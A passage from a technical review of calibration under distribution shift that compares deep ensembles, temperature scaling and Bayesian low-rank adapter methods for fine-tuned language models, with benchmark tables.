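At strength 5, HMC had a lower ECE than the deep ensemble, but it was 14 percentage points less accurate and had a worse log loss (1.23 against 0.94). The HMC study used no data augmentation, which may explain part of the accuracy gap.

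The signed values also show that a method can look robust because it starts out underconfident. SWAG was underconfident by about 4 points on the original images. Corruption lowered its accuracy faster than its confidence, so it was almost calibrated at strength 5. It would probably become overconfident on more heavily corrupted images.

The change in signed ECE between the two columns is therefore more informative than the final ECE. It was 17 points for the single network, 12 for HMC, 8 for the deep ensemble and 2 for MultiSWAG. The deep ensemble started almost perfectly calibrated, so its starting point does not fully explain its advantage over the single network. The diagonal Gaussian changed by 22 points, more than the single network. Seligmann and colleagues trained it with a KL weight of 0.2, which makes the posterior cold and may have contributed to its overconfidence.

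### Can a larger network replace the ensemble?

A ten-member ensemble has ten times as many parameters as one member, so its advantage might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 networks. Under medium and strong corruption, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the ordinary ones.

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion because they compared ensembles with single networks that performed equally well on the original data. They plotted performance on changed data against performance on the original data, using 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. The deep ensembles, mostly of four networks, followed the same trend as the single networks in accuracy, log loss and Brier score. Their improvement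 on changed data was about what their better performance on the original data would predict.

In one example, a single wider network had nearly the same Brier score as an ensemble of four ResNet-18s, both on the CIFAR-10 test set and on a newly collected version of it. Both also tended to improve on a single ResNet-18 for the same images, and the correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

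These results are compatible with Ovadia and colleagues' test. Abe and colleagues' claim applies only to networks that match the ensemble on the original data, and doubling a network's width does not guarantee that it will match a ten-member ensemble. Someone who can find a network that does may not need the ensemble, but Abe and colleagues acknowledge that finding one is not always easy.

They also question the idea that disagreement gives an ensemble a special warning signal. If the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ is $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, then

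$$U(\text{ensemble}) = \text{average } U(\text{member}) + \sum_k \mathrm{Var}(p_k)$$

where the variance is over the members. For two members that give label A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the average member uncertainty is 0.34 and the disagreement adds 0.08, for a total of 0.42. Members disagreed more on changed data than on original data. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, they disagreed about equally on both. The extra disagreement therefore came from images on which the individual networks were already less certain. Exact Bayesian inference, by contrast, does produce extra disagreement on unfamiliar data, which can be harmful if it comes from weights that the training data never constrained.

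Calibration on changed data is harder to predict than accuracy. Abe and colleagues found little correlation between expected calibration error (ECE) on the original and changed data, so they used the square root of the average squared calibration error. By that measure, ensembles were no better calibrated on changed data than single networks with similar calibration on the original data. The ImageNet networks followed two trends depending on their design, so anyone choosing between a large network and an ensemble needs to test both on changed data.

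Substitutes for an ensemble that use fewer computing resources need the same test. BatchEnsemble saves memory by sharing most weights among its members. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated part of Ovadia and colleagues' protocol with a ResNet-18 and found that BatchEnsemble behaved more like one network than like several. The deep ensemble was the best calibrated method, but at the strongest corruption it still had an ECE of 0.206 and an accuracy of 57.5%.

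### Natural changes and pre-trained networks

Seligmann and colleagues also used WILDS, a collection of data sets with changes that occur in real applications. They started from pre-trained networks and fine-tuned them. The table compares a single network with a deep ensemble on the changed data:

| Task and change | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, single | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
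| Animal photographs, new camera sites | 70.8% | 75.2% | 0.140 | 0.019 |
| Satellite images, different years | 51.8% | 56.9% | 0.353 | 0.128 |
| Satellite images, worst region | 31.0% | 34.2% | 0.526 | 0.271 |
| Cell images, new laboratory batches | 8.3% | 12.2% | 0.262 | 0.071 |
| Toxic comments, all groups | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 42.0% | 41.9% | 0.353 | 0.349 |

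Averaging greatly reduced overconfidence on the image tasks, although much remained in the worst region of the satellite data. It had almost no effect on the comment task. The text classifier was well calibrated over all comments but extremely overconfident on the group where it was least accurate, so an overall ECE would have hidden the problem.

Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the text ensembles failed because all members started from the same pre-trained network and reached nearly the same solution. The shared start can't be the whole explanation, since the members of the image ensembles also shared a pre-trained start and differed only in their initial last layer. Both text tasks used the same small language model, DistilBERT, so the failure may be specific to that model.

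Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, include the temperature-scaled network that the WILDS comparison lacks. They classified sleep stages in recordings from mice, then tested on mice with a different genotype, mice from other laboratories, and rats. The table shows log loss for two network designs:

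| Predictor | U-Sleep, original | U-Sleep, changed | CNN-GRU, original | CNN-GRU, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.186 | 0.481 | 0.161 | 0.423 |
| Single network, temperature-scaled | 0.185 | 0.460 | 0.157 | 0.396 |
| SWAG | 0.138 | 0.376 | 0.137 | 0.361 |
| Deep ensemble, ten networks | 0.142 | 0.299 | 0.141 | 0.347 |
| MultiSWAG, ten networks | 0.133 | 0.311 | 0.136 | 0.352 |

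The ensemble's advantage over the single network was about four times as large on the changed data as on the original data. Temperature scaling provided only 12% of that improvement for U-Sleep and 36% for CNN-GRU. A last-layer Laplace approximation gave the same results as the single network. Better accuracy explains part of the ensemble's improvement in log loss. The reliability diagrams varied between groups of animals, with some methods becoming underconfident. The changed data sets were small, with between 4 and 28 recordings each.

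Large pre-trained networks still need these tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied networks pre-trained on satellite data. Under heavy artificial cloud cover, one of them had an ECE of 0.400, and temperature scaling fitted on clear images left it at 0.403. Ensembles of small classifiers on top of the pre-trained network helped only partly.

### Choosing when to apply the temperature

The best order of averaging and temperature scaling can depend on whether the data will change. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks for eight tasks in which the data changed naturally, including through new scanners, hospitals and staining methods. Fine-tuned pre-trained networks were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, and ensembles of three improved calibration for both. Scaling after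 averaging usually gave the lower ECE on the original data, as in Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, but scaling each member before averaging was consistently better on changed data.

A likely reason is that scaling the members first leaves the ensemble underconfident, which gives it a margin like SWAG's. In the earlier invented example, an ensemble of corrected members had 83% accuracy and 75% confidence. Suppose a new camera lowers accuracy by 15 points and confidence by 5. That ensemble becomes overconfident by 2 points. An ensemble scaled after averaging, with accuracy and confidence both starting at 83%, becomes overconfident by 10.

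While the data stay the same, the margin would make the clinic send too many images for review. It also suits only one size of change. Roschewitz and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added unrelated photographs of textures to the data used for fitting the temperature. This improved single networks' calibration on changed data but often worsened it on the original data, and it often worsened ensembles' calibration on both.

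Labels from the new source allow a more direct correction. If the clinic labels 200 images from its new camera and the classifier is right on 65% of them, the accuracy has a standard error of 3.4 points. That sample is large enough to detect overconfidence of 12 points and to fit a rough new temperature. An ensemble may also help the clinic notice an unannounced change. In the sleep study, a randomly chosen changed recording had higher average uncertainty than an original one 72% of the time with a single U-Sleep network and 83% with MultiSWAG.

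## Applying the method to large language models

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a multiple-choice question, a developer can apply softmax to only the logits for the tokens A, B, C and D. The model then acts as a classifier with four labels, and its confidence is the probability of the letter it chooses. Leaving out the other tokens loses little. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B gave those tokens almost no probability even before fine-tuning. On such questions, averaging the ensemble members' predictions can correct much of a fine-tuned model's overconfidence, but temperature scaling often does about as well.

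### Fine-tuning on a small data set

Fine-tuning trains a pre-trained model further on examples of one task. Pre-training uses enormous amounts of text, but a fine-tuning set may contain only a few hundred examples. Many different parameter vectors then fit the examples equally well, as in the cells with three labels each, so averaging should help more than after pre-training. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) adds that large pre-trained models are already reasonably well calibrated, while fine-tuned ones usually are not.

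A large language model can be poorly calibrated after fine-tuning. Llama2-7B was fine-tuned on the small version of Winogrande, which has 640 training questions. Each question is a sentence with a blank and two possible ways to fill it. The model was right on 67.4% of the test questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.312. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was 98.6%. Its log loss was 3.15, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving both answers a probability of 0.5 every time.

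### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes fine-tuning cheaper by training only a small addition to each chosen weight matrix. If a layer multiplies its input $a$ by a pre-trained matrix $W_0$, the adapted layer computes

$$h = W_0\,a + B A\,a$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. Training changes $A$ and $B$ but leaves $W_0$ alone. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model initially gives the same outputs as the pre-trained one. With $r = 8$ and a $W_0$ of 4,096 by 4,096, the adapter has 65,536 parameters and $W_0$ has 16.8 million. Yang and colleagues' adapters for Llama2-7B had about 6 million parameters in total.

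A Bayesian version treats $W_0$ as known and averages over the posterior of $A$ and $B$ only. A diagonal Gaussian over their 6 million parameters needs 6 million standard deviations, less than 0.1% of the 7 billion needed for the whole model. Even for the adapters, a full curvature matrix would be too large to store, so the Laplace approximation needs further simplification. However, a posterior over only the adapters leaves out any uncertainty about the pre-trained weights.

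### Laplace-LoRA

Yang and colleagues apply the Laplace approximation to a finished adapter:

1. Fine-tune one adapter in the ordinary way.
2. Treat $A$ and $B$ as separate layers and approximate the curvature of each by a Kronecker product. One of the two factors is only 8 by 8. The other can be 4,096 by 4,096, so store a low-rank approximation of it.
3. Choose the width of the prior, either by maximizing an estimate of $p(D)$ on the training data or by minimizing log loss on validation data.
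4. For each question, linearize the model, draw sets of answer logits from the resulting Gaussian and average their softmax probabilities.

Estimating $p(D)$ requires no validation set, which is useful when labels are scarce. A diagonal approximation to the curvature, which ignores correlations between weights, did not consistently improve ECE or log loss. Formulas that ignored correlations between the logits sometimes did worse than sampling.

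To compare the method with temperature scaling, Yang and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data and used it to fit both the temperature and the prior. Besides two sizes of Winogrande, they used science questions (ARC and OpenBookQA) and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ). The table gives the accuracy of the ordinary fine-tuned model, followed by ECE and log loss for each method:

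| Data | Accuracy | Ordinary fine-tuning | Dropout, 10 passes | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 67.0% | 0.308 / 2.75 | 0.295 / 2.54 | 0.128 / 0.68 | 0.078 / 0.66 |
| Winogrande, medium | 73.7% | 0.249 / 2.43 | 0.235 / 2.12 | 0.063 / 0.58 | 0.048 / 0.55 |
| ARC-Challenge | 64.9% | 0.261 / 1.64 | 0.256 / 1.55 | 0.046 / 0.90 | 0.075 / 0.86 |
| ARC-Easy | 85.2% | 0.089 / 0.54 | 0.088 / 0.52 | 0.047 / 0.43 | 0.034 / 0.41 |
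| OpenBookQA | 77.7% | 0.098 / 0.71 | 0.088 / 0.71 | 0.072 / 0.67 | 0.035 / 0.62 |
| BoolQ | 85.8% | 0.074 / 0.43 | 0.075 / 0.43 | 0.025 / 0.35 | 0.019 / 0.34 |

Laplace-LoRA had the best log loss on all six data sets, but its lead over temperature scaling was only 0.01 to 0.05. It raised accuracy by 2 points on ARC-Challenge and changed it by less than half a point on the other five. On small Winogrande, neither correction made the confidence very informative. A classifier that made the same decisions with a constant confidence of 0.67 would have a log loss of 0.63, which is lower than the log loss of either method.

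### Variational adapters

Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation (BLoB), from Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, learns a diagonal Gaussian during fine-tuning. Only $A$ is random. If $B$ were random too, the adapter would add large random changes to the model's outputs from the start of training, and cancelling them would take an impractical number of draws. The procedure is as follows:

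1. Give each entry of $A$ a mean $M_{ij}$ and a standard deviation $G_{ij}^2$. Start $B$ at zero.
2. For each batch of questions, draw random noise and add it to the means. Random sign changes give each question in the batch its own version of the noise.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss and add a weighted KL term, with a Gaussian prior centred on zero.
4. Update $M$, $G$ and $B$ by backpropagation.
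5. After training, draw ten versions of $A$ for each question and average the predicted probabilities.

The entries of $A$ are independent, but multiplying by $B$ mixes them, so the resulting changes to the model's weights are correlated. The KL weight follows its own schedule, so the posterior temperature can differ from 1.

As Shen and colleagues did for IVON, Wang and colleagues also tested the mean adapter as a single network. The table gives accuracy, ECE and log loss for Llama2-7B:

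| Data | Ordinary fine-tuning | BLoB, mean only | BLoB, 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 69.0% / 0.298 / 3.17 | 70.9% / 0.206 / 0.91 | 69.1% / 0.094 / 0.63 |
| Winogrande, medium | 74.5% / 0.206 / 0.95 | 74.6% / 0.112 / 0.60 | 73.7% / 0.030 / 0.54 |
| ARC-Challenge | 69.1% / 0.290 / 2.85 | 70.8% / 0.206 / 1.19 | 68.8% / 0.096 / 0.78 |
| ARC-Easy | 85.7% / 0.131 / 1.17 | 86.7% / 0.094 / 0.56 | 85.6% / 0.036 / 0.40 |
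| OpenBookQA | 81.5% / 0.126 / 0.73 | 82.7% / 0.084 / 0.56 | 81.5% / 0.038 / 0.50 |
| BoolQ | 86.5% / 0.032 / 0.32 | 86.8% / 0.025 / 0.32 | 87.0% / 0.014 / 0.31 |

Most of the improvement in log loss came from the training method, except on BoolQ, where log loss barely changed. Averaging then lowered ECE considerably but reduced accuracy by one or two points on five of the six data sets. Averaging therefore helped here by lowering confidence, and a temperature fitted to the mean adapter might have done the same without the loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues did not include temperature scaling in this comparison.

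They also found Laplace-LoRA less reliable than Yang and colleagues did. When they used the same settings on every data set, its ECE on ARC-Easy was 0.333, compared with 0.054 in Yang and colleagues' test without a validation set.

### Converting a finished adapter

Many developers already have a fine-tuned adapter and don't want to train another. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, turn it into a distribution by adding as much random noise as it can tolerate:

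1. Use a singular value decomposition to write $B = U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,V^\top$, and replace the adapter by the equivalent pair $B' = U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)$ and $A' = V^\top A$.
2. Give every entry in row $i$ of $A'$ a standard deviation of $\sigma/d_i$, with the same $\sigma$ for all layers.
3. Search for the largest $\sigma$ that changes the log loss on the training data by no more than a set tolerance, such as 0.3%.
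4. Draw ten adapters and average their predictions.

Dividing by $d_i$ makes the noise equally large in every direction that the adapter can change. If $d$ contains 2 and 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.01, the noise in the two rows has standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.02. Multiplying by $B'$ then scales both to 0.01.

The search can use the adapter's own answers as labels, so it works without labelled data. Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the search is equivalent to variational inference with some weight on the KL term, though not necessarily the weight that Bayes' rule gives. The tolerance largely determines how much the ten adapters disagree. With a training log loss of 0.1, a tolerance of 0.3% lets the loss rise only to 0.1003, which may allow too little noise to correct severe overconfidence. Shi and colleagues note that one can usually set a larger tolerance for an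 overfitted adapter.

### Ensembles of adapters

The usual method for building deep ensembles also works for adapters. Ten adapters for Llama2-7B have 60 million parameters in total, less than 1% of the model's size, while ten complete models would have 70 billion. But all the members share the pre-trained weights, which limits how much their predictions can differ. Seligmann and colleagues suspected this problem in their text ensembles.

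*LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) tested models with up to 13 billion parameters and found ensembles more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter. Adding stronger regularization, such as weight decay, usually helped further. Yang and colleagues found only small gains from ensembles of three adapters. On the small Winogrande dataset, in their test without a validation set, the ensemble had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.247, compared with 0.312 for one adapter and 0.021 for Laplace-LoRA. Wang and colleagues' ensembles of three improved calibration even less, perhaps partly because they averaged logits, which tends to preserve high confidence.

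*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) compares its ensemble with Laplace-LoRA on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative. The ensemble had better accuracy, log loss and Brier score but a slightly higher ECE, and it made predictions more than ten times as fast. The paper also reports that raising the adapters' rank $r$ too far can worsen calibration.

### Tests on newer models

Most of these results come from Llama2-7B, a model from 2023. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared the methods on Qwen3, a 2025 family of models, in sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They averaged results over four random seeds and used ten draws or ten members for every method that needs several. They also included ScalaBL, a variational method that inserts $r$ random numbers between $B$ and $A$ instead of making all of $A$ random. The results for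 the 8-billion-parameter model are:

| Method | Winogrande small, accuracy | ECE | Log loss | OpenBookQA, accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 0.227 | 2.61 | 92.4% | 0.056 | 0.350 |
| Temperature scaling | 76.0% | 0.126 | 0.58 | 92.4% | 0.033 | 0.221 |
| Dropout | 75.9% | 0.225 | 2.37 | 92.4% | 0.060 | 0.361 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 76.0% | 0.198 | 1.80 | 92.0% | 0.057 | 0.285 |
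| Laplace-LoRA | 76.0% | 0.189 | 0.61 | 92.4% | 0.071 | 0.245 |
| BLoB | 77.1% | 0.108 | 0.61 | 92.3% | 0.033 | 0.217 |
| ScalaBL | 76.1% | 0.125 | 0.65 | 91.9% | 0.026 | 0.210 |
| Training-free conversion | 76.1% | 0.199 | 1.87 | 92.3% | 0.041 | 0.268 |

Temperature scaling had the best log loss on Winogrande and nearly the best on OpenBookQA. The OpenBookQA test set has only 500 questions, so the standard error of an accuracy near 92% is 1.2 points, and small differences in ECE mean little. Training-free conversion left most of the overconfidence on Winogrande in place, as expected with a strict tolerance.

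Larger models also had less miscalibration to correct. With ordinary fine-tuning, ECE on OpenBookQA fell from 0.209 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.046 for the largest, partly because the larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly. Samplawski and colleagues point out that fine-tuning barely improves accuracy on several of the standard data sets, so it is mainly a computationally intensive way to calibrate the model.

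Ensembles did better in some tests with the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters. On medium Winogrande, an ensemble of ten adapters had an ECE of 0.044 and a log loss of 0.360, compared with 0.090 and 0.491 for temperature scaling and 0.070 and 0.416 for BLoB. The ensemble was also about a percentage point more accurate than a single adapter. With the 8-billion-parameter model, however, the ensemble had a worse ECE and log loss than temperature scaling on the same data.

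Some models had low calibration error but accuracy close to chance. On small Winogrande, where each question has two possible answers, BLoB with the smallest Qwen3 model had an ECE of 0.016 but an accuracy of 50.1%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Laplace-LoRA sometimes produced accurate models with high calibration error. On ARC-Challenge, the largest model was right 90.1% of the time but had an ECE of 0.457, so its average confidence was probably about 0.44.

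The benchmark also includes SLAKE, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, with 1,681 training examples. Ordinary fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that accepts images gave an ECE of 0.100 and a log loss of 0.980. Temperature scaling reduced these to 0.032 and 0.270, and BLoB reduced them to 0.049 and 0.276. When Samplawski and colleagues added heavy noise to the scans, the ordinary model's confidence in its wrong answers remained much too high. The Bayesian methods gave lower confidence on their errors, but temperature scaling did too.

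### How much training data matters

Winogrande comes in several sizes with the same test questions, so it can show whether averaging helps most when examples are few. The table gives ECE and log loss for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.264 / 3.03 | 0.132 / 0.64 | 0.126 / 0.72 |
| 640 | 0.227 / 2.61 | 0.126 / 0.58 | 0.108 / 0.61 |
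| 2,558 | 0.170 / 1.42 | 0.103 / 0.52 | 0.066 / 0.44 |
| 10,234 | 0.053 / 0.36 | 0.058 / 0.37 | 0.035 / 0.36 |

BLoB's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is largest with the fewest questions, as the theory predicts. Its log loss is worse than that of temperature scaling with 160 or 640 questions and better with more. Its Brier score is better than that of temperature scaling at all but the largest size. A few very confident mistakes could explain why the two measures disagree.

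The training schedule probably exaggerates the effect of data size. Samplawski and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps of four questions each, or 20,000 questions in total. That is 125 passes over the smallest set but only two over the largest, so some of the overconfidence on the small sets may come from training too long.

Temperature scaling also benefited from the 30,164 validation questions that Samplawski and colleagues used to fit the temperature. A developer with little data wouldn't have that many, and anyone who did would use most of them for training. Yang and colleagues' comparison is more realistic because it held out only 128 of 640 questions for validation. Laplace-LoRA did slightly better than temperature scaling in that comparison. Samplawski and colleagues still recommend temperature scaling as the simpler choice for someone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier.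 They found Bayesian methods most useful where the base model knows little about the task and training data are scarce.

One such use is choosing which examples to label. Samplawski and colleagues started with ten labelled examples of a task of matching graphs to formulas, then repeatedly added the ten on which the sampled adapters disagreed most. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a better log loss than single adapters, with examples for the latter chosen by the uncertainty of each adapter's own predictions. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from choosing better examples and how much from averaging the final predictions.

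### Larger models and unfamiliar questions

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, the largest in any of these experiments. Its method adds about 0.42 million parameters and raises training cost by 20%. The paper reports reductions of up to 84% in ECE and 76% in log loss compared with ordinary LoRA. These reductions do not establish an advantage over simpler corrections, because temperature scaling alone reduced ECE by up to 82% and log loss by up to 76% in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

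Calibration remains difficult on questions unlike the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on OpenBookQA's elementary science questions and tested it on computer science questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Laplace-LoRA reduced ECE from 0.342 to 0.158, but substantial miscalibration remained. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) includes a similar test of another method, C-LoRA, on the newer Llama3.1-8B. C-LoRA's ECE was 0.065 on OpenBookQA but 0.265 on chemistry questions and 0.303 on physics.

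In Samplawski and colleagues' results for the smallest Qwen3 model on MMLU physics questions, ECE was 0.379 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.193 with temperature scaling and 0.161 with BLoB. BLoB's log loss was 1.376, barely below the 1.386 that a uniform guess among four answers would score. BLoB improved calibration mainly by lowering the model's confidence in answers that were little better than guesses.

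### Cost, closed models and free-form answers

Ten draws require ten passes through the entire language model, because even a small change to an early layer affects all the later ones. In Samplawski and colleagues' tests, the sampling methods all ran at similar speeds, much slower than a single adapter. They used hardly any extra memory, because the draws ran one after another. Laplace-LoRA avoids repeated passes but needs derivatives of the answer logits, which made it slower than a single adapter and required far more memory on large models. Yang and colleagues' lower figure of 1–5% extra memory covers fine-tuning and fitting the posterior, not prediction.

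All these methods need access to the model's weights or to a service that can train adapters, which rules out many closed models. If a provider returns answer-token probabilities, a user can still apply temperature scaling. Otherwise the user can prompt the model for a confidence estimate, or sample several answers and count how many agree. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that prompted estimates can be better calibrated than token probabilities, while Shi and colleagues call their reliability controversial. Repeated samples from one fixed model don't measure uncertainty about its parameters.

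Free-form answers raise a further problem because the probability of a sentence differs from the probability that its content is correct. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" 40% of the time, "It is Paris" 30% of the time, "The capital is Paris" 20% of the time and "Lyon" 10% of the time. The most likely wording has a probability of 0.4, but the three wordings that name Paris have a total probability of 0.9. Long answers widen the gap. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of only 0.36.

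Semantic entropy, which Shi and colleagues mention as an alternative to Bayesian adapters, measures uncertainty over groups of sampled answers that mean the same thing. A developer could apply the same measure to answers from several adapters in a Bayesian ensemble, but would need a reliable way to decide which answers are equivalent and which are correct before measuring calibration. Wang and colleagues list text generation as an open question for BLoB.

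Even on multiple-choice questions, the final token's probability can be misleading if the model writes out its reasoning first. Suppose two of three attempts end in A and the third in B, each with a final-token probability of 0.99. The model's overall probability for A is closer to two thirds than to 0.99. To account for this, a developer would have to average over several chains of reasoning as well as several adapters, which multiplies the number of passes again.
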